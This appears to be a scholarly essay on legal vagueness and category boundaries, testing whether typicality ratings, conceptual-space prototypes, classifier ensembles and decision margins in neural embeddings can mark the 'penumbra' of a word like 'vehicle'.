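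A similar confusion appears in legal scholarship. Lee and Mouritsen (2018) studied the words that accompany "vehicle" in large collections of text and concluded that people overwhelmingly use it to refer to automobiles. "Bicycle" and "airplane" were absent from the fifty words most associated with it, so they asked whether these were possible but unattested meanings. But a rule about vehicles covers more than the most common kind. Gries and colleagues add that accompanying words are a poor guide even to what is typical. "Electric" came first in the list from recent texts, although the typical vehicle is not yet electric. People mention what a reader would not assume, so they write "front wheel" but hardly ever "round wheel". Gries and colleagues extend the criticism to embeddings, which are also learned from accompanying words.

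Hampton offers a possible explanation of why judgments of typicality and membership can differ. Some features distinguish typical members of a category from untypical ones, while different features distinguish members from non-members. Most cars have four wheels, so a car with three is untypical. All cars can carry people, so this ability does little to distinguish one car from another, but it helps to distinguish cars from other things. People would therefore give more weight to the number of wheels when they judge typicality, and to the ability to carry people when they judge membership. Hampton calls this account speculative. It fits the hearse well, because a hearse differs from everyday vehicles in its use and shape but has an engine and wheels and travels on roads.

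Each set of weights stretches some directions in a space and shrinks others, which changes the distances between points. Ordinary cosine similarity uses one fixed set of weights. Even if it matched people's judgments of typicality perfectly, it could still be the wrong measure of whether a case clearly belongs to a category.

### The defence of typicality

Cases like the counterfeit coin could be rare enough for typicality to remain a good guide in practice. Hampton tested this by reanalysing McCloskey and Glucksberg's data on 482 items in 17 categories, including vehicles. An item's average typicality had a correlation of 0.89 with the share of people who said it belonged to the category. Obvious non-members, such as a car as an animal, explain part of this correlation. But when he kept only the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of people accepted, and allowed for differences between the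 categories, the correlation between predicted and actual shares was still 0.85. This is good evidence that more people usually accept an item as a member when it is more typical, even among doubtful cases.

The fitted curve was

P(yes) = Φ(0.57 T − 2.91),

where T is typicality on the ten-point scale after a correction for differences between categories. People split evenly at a typicality of about 5.1. If a case is doubtful whenever between 5% and 95% say yes, the curve puts the doubtful band between about 2.2 and 8.0, which is most of the scale. If the limits are 20% and 80%, the band shrinks to between 3.6 and 6.6. The curve rises smoothly through all of these values, so it gives no reason to prefer one pair of limits. Typicality therefore does well on the order test, but it fails the boundary test even when people supply the ratings and no embedding is involved.

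A strong correlation can also hide large errors about particular items, and courts have to decide particular cases. Among candidates for fish with typicality ratings between 5 and 6, the share of people who accepted them as fish ranged from 20% to 90%. Hampton found that 36 items in all, or 7.5%, lay far from the curve relating typicality to acceptance. People accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than their typicality predicted, and tomatoes and olives as fruits more often. They also accepted stoves and refrigerators as furniture less often than predicted, perhaps because they thought of these items as appliances.

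To find out why, Hampton asked 20 students in Chicago to sort the items more finely. They could answer that a thing belonged "only technically speaking", meaning that it was a member but unlike typical ones. This answer made up 25% of responses for vehicles, the highest of any category, compared with an average of about 10%. People evidently recognize many vehicles that do not resemble the usual ones. These answers helped to explain the departures from the curve for animals, but not for human-made things. Across the categories as a whole, people also gave unfamiliar things, such as the sampan (a kind of boat), lower typicality ratings than their membership warranted. A low typicality rating may therefore mean only that people do not know the thing well, which is a problem for the unfamiliarity test.

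### Clusters in trained models

Legal scholars considered prototypes in neural networks long before today's language models. Around 1990, the German legal theorist Lothar Philipps asked whether legal decisions rest on applying rules or on recognizing prototypes, and used neural networks as a model of recognizing prototypes. In 1993, Trevor Bench-Capon trained networks on invented claims for a welfare benefit to study open texture. The networks decided nearly all new claims correctly without learning all the conditions for the benefit, so their success did not show that they decided for the right reasons.

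Modern models allow a more direct comparison with the psychologists' data. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from the studies of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg. It uses embeddings of these items from more than forty models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. It could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because the analysis required internal vectors.

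They first asked whether the items form the same groups in a model as they do for people. They grouped the items using k-means, which chooses centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items and repeats. They then compared the result with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, a score that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. The static embeddings scored about 0.45 on average, and the best layers of the models reached about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. The points therefore contain much of the human grouping. But the researchers set the number of groups in advance, and k-means produces that many whether or not there are gaps between them. A good score therefore shows that birds tend to lie near other birds and furniture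 near other furniture, but not where either category ends.

The models did much worse on typicality. For each item, Shani and colleagues computed the cosine between its embedding and that of the category's name, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared the order of these scores with human ratings. The correlation reached 0.38 for BERT's static embeddings but was below 0.15 for most text-generating models. The layers that grouped items best were also worse than the static embeddings at ranking them by typicality. This roughly fits Hampton's suggestion that separating categories and ranking their members require different weights, though the experiment was not designed to test it.

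These correlations do not necessarily conflict with Choi's 0.857 for vehicles, because that figure concerned membership and his list ran from trucks to crutches. Shani and colleagues used typicality ratings, which are harder to reproduce when most of the items belong to the category. Their test also measures closeness to the category's name, which need not be near the average of its members. For example, "color" may be far from "red", as Tobia found, even if "red" is in the middle of the color words. A more direct test would measure each item's distance from the average of the clear members and compare it with the share of people who said yes in 1978.

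Shani and colleagues also compared how compact the groups are. Their score for a grouping C of items X is

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of an item from the centre of its group),

where I(X; C) is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is, and β, which they set to 1, weights the two terms. Eight items in two groups of four, for example, have I = 1 bit. The groups that k-means found had lower scores than the human categories, and the researchers conclude that language models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. This is less surprising than it sounds, because k-means searches for groups with small distances from their centres, and these distances are part of the score. The result does suggest that human categories are not the tightest groups in the space. People keep some members that lie a long way out, as they do with the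 penguin and the hearse.

A category can also have a geometric form that does not depend on distance from a centre. In *Using Grounded Word Representations to Study Theories of Lexical Concepts*, Ebert and Pavlick (2019) represented photographs as points and modelled each concept both as a bell-shaped distribution around the average photograph and as the smallest convex region containing all the examples. The region was better for deciding whether one concept includes another, as "bird" includes "owl", with an accuracy of 0.90. The distribution seemed better for deciding what an individual photograph shows, though they call their results preliminary. A convex region would count a hearse in the training examples as fully a vehicle, however odd it looked. But the region's edge depends on the oddest examples, so one mislabelled photograph could shift that edge a long way.

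Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) found a related structure in language models, which they describe in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They represent a set of simple categories, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as a simplex, a shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron. More complex concepts form polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. They tested this on Google's Gemma model with 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. Concepts at different levels of the hierarchy were at right angles, in a sense they define. If this holds for vehicles, then what makes a hearse unlike other vehicles could lie in a direction that has no effect on how far it counts as a vehicle. That would separate typicality from membership, as the law needs. But WordNet records only whether one concept falls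 under another, not how many people would agree, so the sides of a polytope do not show where membership becomes doubtful.

### Distance from the average document

A model receives a court's cases as documents rather than single words. In *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, Zhu, Duan and Li (2026) studied posts from 28 Reddit communities, 17 of them about mental health. They averaged the embeddings of each community's posts to obtain its prototype, then compared the distances between prototypes with a table of the symptoms that experts associate with each community. For the mental-health communities, the correlation was 0.54 in a small pretrained model and 0.63 in a larger one. Training the models to recognize the communities raised it to 0.71 and 0.76. Some of the match reflects shared topics, since controlling for topics across all 28 communities reduced the small pretrained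 model's correlation from 0.70 to 0.42.

This is fairly good evidence that distances between averages can reflect how experts relate whole categories. The evidence about individual posts is weaker. Zhu and colleagues treat a post far from its own community's prototype as likely to be near a boundary. But a post's label records only where its author chose to publish it, and the researchers did not measure whether people would disagree about where it belonged.

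The geometry of embeddings may also make it hard to identify clear cases by their closeness to a prototype. In an idealized model where posts scatter around the prototype equally in all directions, the average squared distance from it is dσ², where d is the number of dimensions and σ is the spread in each. The smaller model has 1,024 dimensions, so with σ = 1 a post is typically about 32 units from the prototype, and nearly all posts lie between 30 and 34. Almost no posts are close to the prototype, and clear cases are about as far from it as any others. Real embeddings scatter less evenly, so their distances vary more, but few clear cases may be near the prototype even then.

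Distance from the centre also leaves out direction. Suppose that one community's prototype is at 0 on a line and another's is at 10. Posts at −4 and 4 are equally far from the first prototype, but the post at −4 is 14 units from the second and the post at 4 is only 6. Zhu and colleagues capture this difference with a separate measure, which subtracts the distance to a post's own prototype from the distance to the nearest other one. It gives 10 for the post at −4 and 2 for the post at 4. The hearse is more like the post at −4, because it is unusual for a vehicle but isn't close to another category.

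## Borderline regions between prototypes

Comparing a case's distances to two prototypes also gives a boundary between their categories, made up of the points where the two distances are equal. The Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors built a general theory of concepts around this idea in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). Philosophers later extended the theory so that it yields a region of doubtful cases, which makes it the most fully worked-out geometric theory of anything like a penumbra.

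### Conceptual spaces

In a conceptual space, each dimension stands for a quality, each thing is a point, and distance represents dissimilarity. Colour space, for example, has dimensions for hue, saturation and brightness. Researchers usually build such a space by asking people how similar various things are, then looking for an arrangement of points whose distances match the answers. Douven reports in *The Rationality of Vagueness* that just three dimensions are enough to predict quite well how similar people will find two faces.

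A concept is a region of the space. Gärdenfors proposed that the regions of natural concepts are convex, so a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. If two shades are red, every shade on the line between them is red too. He argued that convex regions are easier to learn and remember, but Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, finds the requirement problematic even by the theory's own standards. Legal rules give another reason for doubt. Suppose an ambulance lies between a delivery van and a fire engine. A bylaw that bans vehicles but exempts ambulances then leaves a hole in the banned region. Adding a dimension for medical use could remove the hole, but someone would have to think of it.

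To divide a space into concepts, Gärdenfors assigned each point to its nearest prototype, much as one might assign each house in a town to its nearest fire station. Mathematicians call the result a Voronoi diagram. The cell belonging to prototype pᵢ contains every point x for which

d(x, pᵢ) ≤ d(x, pⱼ) for every other prototype pⱼ,

where d is distance. With straight-line distance, all the cells are convex.

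The borderline cases in this diagram are the points equally far from two prototypes, and there are far too few of them. A colour on the border of red and orange usually stays borderline after a slight change, but in the diagram almost any change would make it clearly red or clearly orange. One borderline shade also could not be more reddish than another, because each would be exactly as close to red as to orange. Douven, Decock and colleagues (2013) call this the thickness problem in *Vagueness: A Conceptual Spaces Approach*.

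### Many prototypes, many boundaries

A concept rarely has one best example. Many slightly different shades, for instance, are equally typical of red. Their solution therefore replaces each prototype point with a region of equally good prototypes. Choosing one point from each region gives an ordinary Voronoi diagram, and a different choice gives a slightly different one. Together, the boundaries of all these diagrams fill a band. A point is a clear case of a concept if it falls in that concept's cell in every diagram, and a borderline case if it does so in only some of them.

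Suppose all objects lie on a line, with vehicle prototypes from 0 to 2 and non-vehicle prototypes from 8 to 10. Each boundary is halfway between one chosen vehicle prototype and one chosen non-vehicle prototype. The lowest boundary is therefore (0 + 8)/2 = 4 and the highest is (2 + 10)/2 = 6. Anything below 4 is a vehicle whichever prototypes are chosen, so it belongs to the core. Anything above 6 is clearly not a vehicle, which is also a settled case on Hart's account. The penumbra lies between 4 and 6.

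The position of a case within the penumbra also matters. If both prototypes are drawn uniformly and independently, the share of choices that make a case at x a vehicle is

V(x) = 1 − (x − 4)²/2 for x from 4 to 5,
V(x) = (6 − x)²/2 for x from 5 to 6.

| Position of the case | Choices that make it a vehicle |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 4.1 | 99.5% |
| 4.5 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 5.5 | 12.5% |
| 7 | 0% |

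This comes closer than any cosine score to passing the boundary test. The positions of the prototypes determine the limits of the penumbra, so nobody has to decide that 0.6 is similar enough. But people still have to supply the prototypes, which is especially difficult for non-vehicles. Blue has green as a neighbour, but it is hard to say what a typical non-vehicle is. A lawyer who wants the rule to cover bicycles could propose sandwiches and benches as typical non-vehicles, since they are far from vehicles. Her opponent could propose prams and wheelbarrows, which are closer to vehicles. If the opponent's examples moved the non-vehicle prototypes from 8–10 to 6–8, the penumbra would run from 3 to 5, and the share for a case at 4.5 would drop from 87.5% to 12.5%.

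On a line, the penumbra is always half as wide as the two prototype regions combined. Douven, Decock and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary person for whom typical green runs from 500 to 520 nanometres, typical yellow from 570 to 580 and typical red from 650 to 660. Her borderline cases should run from about 535 to 550 between green and yellow, but only from about 610 to 620 between yellow and red. This prediction is bold because it makes vagueness depend entirely on how much counts as typical. It seems less plausible for Hart's bicycle. If everybody's ideas of a typical vehicle and a typical non-vehicle each narrowed to a single model, the penumbra should vanish, even though a bicycle would still have the mixture of features that made it doubtful for Hart.

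### The colour experiments

Douven, Wenmackers and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Graded Membership*, tested the model on blue and green in CIELUV, a colour space designed so that equal distances look like equal differences on a screen. To locate the prototypes, they had 252 people online click on typical blues and greens in pictures of many colours. They took 144 shades of each colour from the more central clicks and asked 290 people to pick the most typical ones. The results marked out regions of typical blue and typical green. The researchers sampled 1,000 points from each region and paired every blue point with every green one, which gave a million boundaries. A shade's predicted degree of blueness was the share of these boundaries that put it on the blue side.

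The same 290 people also judged patches from three series, each running from clear blue to clear green in 14 steps. For each patch, they had to choose between "blue" and "green". The table compares the predictions with their answers. The first two columns of figures give the patch number at which answers split evenly, and the last two give how much the share of "blue" falls per patch at that point.

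| Series | Even split, predicted | Even split, observed | Steepness, predicted | Steepness, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.16 | 9.67 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 11.82 | 10.79 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 7.38 | 8.30 | 1.02 | 0.51 |

The model predicted where opinion would split evenly to within about one patch every time, and the researchers did not adjust it to fit the answers. This is impressive for a theory that philosophers and linguists developed mostly without data. The model predicted the width of the doubtful region less accurately. In the third series, opinion shifted only half as steeply as predicted, so people disagreed over a much wider range of shades than expected. The researchers suggest that straight-line distance may represent colour differences well only over short stretches, and the third series is about twice as long as the others.

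They also argue that the model can distinguish the first two series, which lie close together. Its predictions for the second series fit that series' answers better than they fit the first series' answers. But the predictions for the first series fit the second series' answers better than the second series' own predictions do, with a total squared error of 0.12 against 0.29. The same happened when they repeated the task with new participants (0.14 against 0.35). The model therefore predicts roughly where blue gives way to green, but less precisely than they claim.

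The answers also don't show whether the model predicts disagreement between people or hesitation within each person. As with the students who judged furniture, people could disagree without any of them hesitating, because each might switch from "blue" to "green" at a different patch. In a third experiment, the researchers had people rate patches on sliders, for instance from "green" to "blue". The ratings changed more gradually than the share of people choosing each word had, and the model fitted them less well. Some of this may reflect people avoiding the ends of a scale, but it also suggests that individuals see the middle patches as intermediate. That matters for law because a judge who finds a case doubtful isn't merely predicting that her colleagues will disagree.

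Blue and green also suit such a test unusually well, because people can point to typical examples of both. *Vagueness, graded membership, and conceptual spaces* (Douven, 2016) extended the approach to the shapes of objects, which still have typical examples. Typical cases of "tall" or "expensive" are harder to identify, because such words apply to all sorts of things and have no upper limit that could serve as a reference point (*Typicality and graded membership in dimensional adjectives*, 2018). A rule against "excessive noise" raises the same difficulty.

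### Truth on every boundary

In 1975, long before anyone drew multiple boundaries in a conceptual space, Kit Fine proposed that a vague word has many acceptable sharp versions. A statement is "supertrue" if it is true on all of them and "superfalse" if it is false on all of them. On this view, called supervaluationism, "this is a vehicle" is supertrue of a case at 3, superfalse of a case at 7 and neither of a case at 4.5. Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues object in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) that the theory doesn't address where the boundaries lie. The prototype regions determine this, at least for concepts that have them.

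The percentages were a later addition to the view. Early versions allowed any way of dividing up the unclear cases, however odd. In 1995, the linguists Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee allowed only divisions that respect similarity to the prototype. If Bob is more adult than Alma, no boundary may count Alma as an adult but not Bob. They then defined Bob's degree of adulthood as the share of allowed boundaries that count him as an adult. But there are many ways to measure a share of infinitely many boundaries, and they admitted that they could not single one out. *What is Graded Membership?* (Decock and Douven, 2014) used the geometry of the space to choose one.

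Even inside the penumbra, some statements hold on every boundary. If a case at 5 is a vehicle, then so is a case at 4.5, although neither is settled alone. This gives a simple picture of Hart's claim that a decision makes a rule more determinate. Suppose a court holds that the case at 5 is a vehicle, and later courts discard every boundary below 5. The case at 4.5 then joins the core, and the share of boundaries that count a case at 5.5 as a vehicle rises from 12.5% to 25%. The penumbra shrinks to the stretch between 5 and 6, although no point has moved. But the picture leaves out the court's reasons, which on Horty's account of precedent determine which later cases the decision controls.

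The same figures also fit a rival view, the epistemic theory of vagueness, which Timothy Williamson defends. It holds that "vehicle" has one precise boundary that nobody knows. The 87.5% would then be the probability that the boundary lies above 4.5. Hart thought that someone must take responsibility for deciding the bicycle's case, whereas Williamson's view implies that there is already a right answer. No measurement of the points could show which of them is right.

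### The edges of the penumbra

The penumbra has sharp edges at 4 and 6, so a case at 3.99 is clear and a case at 4.01 is borderline, although nobody could tell them apart. Yet it seems vague which things are borderline vehicles, as well as which things are vehicles. Philosophers call this the problem of higher-order vagueness.

Douven, Decock and colleagues answer partly by pointing out that some philosophers doubt that higher-order vagueness exists. In *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, Wright (2010) accepts that introducing a separate word for the borderline cases would not make our language precise, but he questions whether this commits us to an endless hierarchy of borderline kinds. Douven, Decock and colleagues argue that even if it does, their model is more realistic than one in which the border has no thickness.

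A more direct answer is that people may be unsure how much each dimension counts, and therefore unsure exactly where the penumbra's edges lie. On the vehicle line, the penumbra might begin anywhere between 3.8 and 4.2, but a case at 5 is borderline wherever it begins. This explains how something can be a clear borderline case. But the range from 3.8 to 4.2 also has sharp ends, so the same problem arises for that range.

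Douven now prefers an answer based on degrees. The share of choices that make a case a vehicle falls only from 100% at 3.99 to 99.995% at 4.01, which explains well why people never experience a sudden change from clear to doubtful. The model still has an edge, though, between the cases on which all boundaries agree and the rest. This may be harmless for Hart's purposes, since he drew no sharp line between core and penumbra.

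The edges of the penumbra also depend on where the typical cases end. If the typical vehicles ran from 0 to 2.4, the penumbra would end at 6.2 instead of 6. Douven, Decock and colleagues suggest that hesitation over whether a shade is typically red is evidence that it is not. The colour researchers found no obvious cut-off for what counted as typical, so they tried four. Their overall results barely changed, which suggests that the exact cut-off does not matter much.

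### Spaces without agreed dimensions

The theory needs a space in which distance matches human judgments of similarity. Douven notes that the red, green and blue values in drawing programs place colours in a three-dimensional space, but that distances in this space do not match the differences people see. Embeddings may have the same problem, since nothing in their training requires a distance of 2 to mean twice the dissimilarity of a distance of 1.

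It is also unclear how much weight each dimension should have. The general formula in the theory is

d(x, y) = √[w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + … + wₘ(xₘ − yₘ)²],

where each weight w says how much a dimension counts. Take an invented space with one dimension for carrying people and one for engine power. The vehicle prototype is at (0, 0), the non-vehicle prototype at (6, 6) and the bicycle at (2, 5), so it resembles vehicles on the first dimension and non-vehicles on the second. With equal weights, its squared distance is 4 + 25 = 29 from the vehicle and 16 + 1 = 17 from the non-vehicle, which makes it a non-vehicle. If carrying people counts four times as much, the figures are 41 and 65, and it becomes a vehicle. For colours, researchers can estimate the weights by asking people which shades look alike. For a legal rule, the right weights depend partly on what the rule is for, and the theory cannot supply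 them.

Douven, Decock and colleagues, who support the approach, say it works very well for perceptual concepts but does not obviously apply to more complex and abstract ones, and "vehicle" in a bylaw is surely one of these. Douven also points out that a prototype is the best example of a concept, so the concept has to come first. An analyst who has only embeddings therefore cannot find the prototypes of "vehicle" by geometry alone, and must first ask people which things are clearly vehicles.

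One could apply the theory to learned representations by using the embeddings of the clear cases as prototypes. This version would be cruder, because the examples are separate points rather than a continuous region. Suppose the vehicles lie at 0 and 2 on a line and the non-vehicles at 8 and 10. The midpoints of the four possible pairs put boundaries at 4, 5, 5 and 6. Cases at 4.1 and 4.9 would then both count as vehicles under exactly three of the four boundaries, although 4.1 is closer to the vehicles.

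The theory also has a problem with strange cases. A thing at −40 is unlike any vehicle anyone has seen, but it is still closer to every vehicle prototype than to any non-vehicle. The theory therefore classifies it as a perfectly clear vehicle and fails the unfamiliarity test.

### Classifiers that disagree

The closest thing to this theory in machine learning is an ensemble, a group of classifiers that engineers train separately on the same task. Each classifier usually starts from different random numbers and may also train on a different sample of the examples, so its boundary ends up in a slightly different place. If seven out of eight classifiers classify a scooter as covered by the rule, the result is much like the 87.5% for the case at 4.5. An ensemble needs neither prototypes nor an agreed measure of distance, so it avoids some of the difficulties with learned spaces.

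In the theory, every boundary comes from an equally good choice of prototypes, so each is an acceptable way to sharpen the word, but the boundaries in an ensemble vary because of accidents of training. One classifier may have learned that anything photographed on grass is not a vehicle. If it votes against a car in the park, its vote is a mistake and does not make the car a borderline case. Fine's theory would exclude such a boundary, but an ensemble includes it unless somebody notices the error.

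Unanimity is also weak evidence that a case belongs to the core. All the classifiers learn from the same labels, so if one cautious official labelled every bicycle as a vehicle, the classifiers will probably all agree that bicycles are vehicles, whatever the public thinks. Small ensembles can agree by chance too. If each classifier has an independent 87.5% chance of saying yes, ten of them will all say yes about 26% of the time (0.875¹⁰), and it would take 35 to bring this below 1%. The apparent size of the core therefore depends on how many classifiers the engineers train.

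A split vote among the classifiers in an ensemble can have at least two causes. The training set may contain too few scooters to fix the boundary near them, or people may disagree about whether scooters are vehicles. More examples should remove the first kind of split, but they may also remove the second, because every classifier can learn that people are divided. If the training set contains thousands of bicycles, and people labelled half of them vehicles and half not, each well-trained classifier should give a bicycle a probability of about 0.5. The classifiers then agree that the case is doubtful. If five classifiers instead give a strange new machine 0.99 and five give it 0.01, the average is also 0.5, but the classifiers disagree strongly.

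Hart's bicycle is like the first of these cases because it is familiar but still doubtful. An analyst who looked only for disagreement between classifiers would find the strange machine but miss the bicycle. To find both, she would also have to check each classifier's confidence.

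## Margin: distance from the line between yes and no

A classifier's confidence about a case usually depends on the case's margin, or distance from the decision boundary. If small margins mark the penumbra, the doubtful cases form a strip along the boundary, with clear vehicles on one side and clear non-vehicles on the other.

### Calculating a margin

A linear classifier gives each case x a score,

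s(x) = w · x + b,

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. It answers yes if the score is positive and no if it is negative, so the boundary consists of the points where the score is zero. The margin is

m(x) = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖.

Suppose a space has two dimensions, a thing's power and its usefulness as transport. Let w be (3, 4), which has length 5, and let b be −18.

| Case | Position | Score | Answer | Margin |
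|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | (6, 5) | 20 | yes | 4.0 |
| bicycle | (1, 4) | 1 | yes | 0.2 |
| sandwich | (0, 0) | −18 | no | 3.6 |

The proposal needs this result, but the margin of 0.2 does not measure how doubtful the bicycle is. Many classifiers turn the score into a probability of yes with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which gives the bicycle 73%. If w and b were ten times larger, the boundary and all the margins would stay the same, but the bicycle's probability would rise to 99.995%.

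A neural network's last layer usually computes a linear score for each possible answer. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) defines the margin as the highest score minus the second highest. If these are 2.0 and 1.5, the margin is 0.5 and the top answer is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as probable as the runner-up. Dividing the margin by the length of the difference between the two answers' weight vectors gives the distance to the boundary between those answers in the last layer. In earlier layers the boundary is usually curved, so no such simple formula applies.

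### Williamson's margin for error

Philosophers of vagueness use "margin" in a different sense. Williamson's "margin for error" is meant to explain why nobody knows where the precise boundary that he thinks "vehicle" has lies. He holds that someone can know that a thing is a vehicle only if everything very similar to it is also a vehicle. Suppose the true boundary is at 5 on a line, vehicles lie below it, and people cannot reliably distinguish cases less than 0.3 apart. Someone who calls the case at 4.9 a vehicle is right by luck rather than knowledge, because she would have said the same about the case at 5.1. Williamson adds that small changes in how people use the word would shift the boundary without anyone noticing.

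Williamson's borderline cases therefore also form a strip along a line, here from 4.7 to 5.3. But a margin for error is the minimum distance from the line that knowledge requires, whereas a classifier's margin is the actual distance of a particular case from the classifier's boundary. Anyone with access to a classifier's weights can also work out where its boundary is, but this would not reveal the boundary Williamson thinks nobody can find.

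### Photographs with many labels

Distance from a classifier's boundary has predicted people's answers about photographs fairly well. Sofer, Crouzet and Serre (2015), in *Explaining the Timing of Natural Scene Understanding with a Computational Model*, trained classifiers to sort natural scenes and measured how far each image lay from the boundary. The distances accurately predicted how people's responses varied across sorting tasks and sets of images.

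Studying disagreement directly requires many people's judgments of the same image. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgments of 10,000 small colour photographs, about 51 for each. Participants assigned each photograph to one of ten categories, such as automobile, truck, airplane and bird. On average 95% of the answers matched the official label, but for one photograph only 9% did.

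Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks*, tried to predict these answers from the photographs' positions inside trained networks. In their simplest model, each category has a prototype, and people's choices depend on the squared distances to the prototypes. For two categories, A and B, the formula is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γD)), where D = d(x, B)² − d(x, A)².

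If A is at 0 on a line and B is at 10, then D = (10 − x)² − x² = 20(5 − x), which is 20 times the distance from the midpoint, negative on B's side. In the model, disagreement therefore depends only on the signed margin. The number γ controls how quickly opinion changes near the boundary. For a case at 4, the share choosing A is 88% if γ is 0.1 but only 55% if γ is 0.01. The researchers had to estimate γ from people's answers, so the geometry did not determine the width of the doubtful strip.

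Some models with flat boundaries predicted people's choices better than the networks' own output probabilities did, but only after the researchers had fitted the models to human answers. When they simply used the average of each category's members as its prototype, the predictions were worse than the networks' own. Positions from a network that had learned without labels gave much poorer predictions than positions from networks trained on the ten categories. The published version, *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks* (2020), concludes that rich image representations work best when combined with flexible models of human judgment.

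These results are good evidence that a signed margin can pass the order test, at least for photographs. However, most of the disagreement is of a different kind from Hart's. The photographs were only 32 pixels square, and Peterson and colleagues chose them partly because the low resolution makes people's answers vary. A sharper photograph would settle whether a blurred shape is a bird or an airplane, but people can see a bicycle clearly and still disagree about whether it is a vehicle.

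### Possible events and next words

Written descriptions avoid the problem of blurred images. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how language models represent events that are probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable, such as chilling a drink using ice, snow, fire or "yesterday". They paired sentences from two of these categories, recorded the model's internal vector at the final full stop of each, and subtracted one vector from the other. They averaged these differences to get a direction in the model's space. They could then locate a new sentence along this direction by taking the dot product of its vector with the direction.

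They used three such directions to predict how people would classify each event. The table shows the share of people who called an event possible and two predictions based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. One uses the directions, and the other uses only the probability the model assigns to the sentence.

| Someone is about to … | People | Directions | Sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
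| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

The directions put the cases in the right order, with the doubtful one in between, and the sentence probabilities do not. More generally, people disagreed more about sentences that lay between the clusters. But Lepori and colleagues fitted their predictions to people's answers about the other sentences, so people again determined where the boundaries lay. Some of the disagreement may also come from ignorance. A Californian schoolboy stayed awake for eleven days in the winter of 1963–64, so staying awake for five is possible, and people who learned this would presumably stop doubting it.

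Mabrok ran six small language models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages and recorded the margin between the two most probable candidates for each next word. In every model, about 5% of positions had margins below roughly 0.05, where the top candidate is only about 5% more probable than the runner-up. Mabrok infers that language contains a fixed amount of ambiguity that larger models cannot remove.

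The evidence for a fixed amount is weak. It comes from three model families, with one small and one large model in each. The 5th percentile of the margins was 15% higher in the larger model in one family, 10% higher in another and 2% lower in the third. Each model had about 1,800 positions, so only about 90 margins fell below each percentile. Even the largest model is tiny by current standards.

Mabrok's result concerns next words, not category membership. After "she parked the", the words "car" and "van" might have nearly equal scores, although nobody doubts which things are cars. Conversely, a model may give "vehicle" a probability close to 1 as the next word in a judgment about a bicycle. A small next-word margin therefore doesn't show that the model is uncertain whether a rule applies.

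### Lines that nobody drew

A classifier can find a boundary whether or not people recognize one. In a space with d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any d + 1 points however they are labeled, provided the points don't line up in some special way. An analyst with 1,024 numbers per case could label 1,000 cases by tossing a coin and still find a boundary that classifies all of them correctly. Every case would have a margin, even though the labels followed no rule. Testing on new cases would reveal the problem, because the classifier would be right only about half the time.

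That check would not help with the park rule, where people agree about the clear cases but draw no line through the doubtful ones. Suppose an analyst has examples of vehicles at positions up to 4 on a line and examples of non-vehicles from 6 upwards. Any boundary between 4 and 6 classifies them all correctly. A support vector machine, a classifier that makes the smallest margin as large as possible, puts the boundary at 5. If the analyst removes the non-vehicles below 9, the boundary moves to 6.5. A bicycle at 5, which was on the boundary, now has a margin of 1.5, even though people's judgments about bicycles have not changed.

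The margin of a doubtful case depends partly on which clear cases are in the training set. A classifier trained on court reports, where the clearest cases are rare, might have a very different boundary from one trained on everyday examples.

### Clear cases near the line

A case can also have a small margin because the model has not learned enough. When Lepori and colleagues tested their directions on new sets of sentences, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters did much worse than larger ones. They also followed one model, OLMo 2, through its training. It first learned to distinguish inconceivable events from the rest, and only at the end learned to distinguish improbable events from impossible ones. Early in training, the model would have had trouble separating chilling a drink with snow from chilling it with fire, even though people have no doubt that fire cannot chill a drink.

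If a small margin comes from ignorance, further training should enlarge it, just as it should help resolve a split vote in an ensemble. A strange case can also receive a large margin, and detecting this requires a measure of how unfamiliar the case is.

Even a well-trained network can place an obvious case close to the line. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that tiny changes to a photograph, often invisible to people, could make a network misclassify it. Such altered inputs, called adversarial examples, are possible partly because a photograph contains so many numbers. An image 32 pixels square has 3,072, one for each of three colours at each pixel. Suppose a linear classifier gives an image a score of 6 and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Changing each number by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.02, or about 6.1, which takes it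 below zero and changes the answer. If the numbers run from 0 to 1, a person would hardly notice the change.

The image's margin in this example is about 1.08, fifty times the change in any single number, but many small changes in the right direction can add up to move the image across the line. Distances in a network's space therefore do not necessarily match differences that matter to people.

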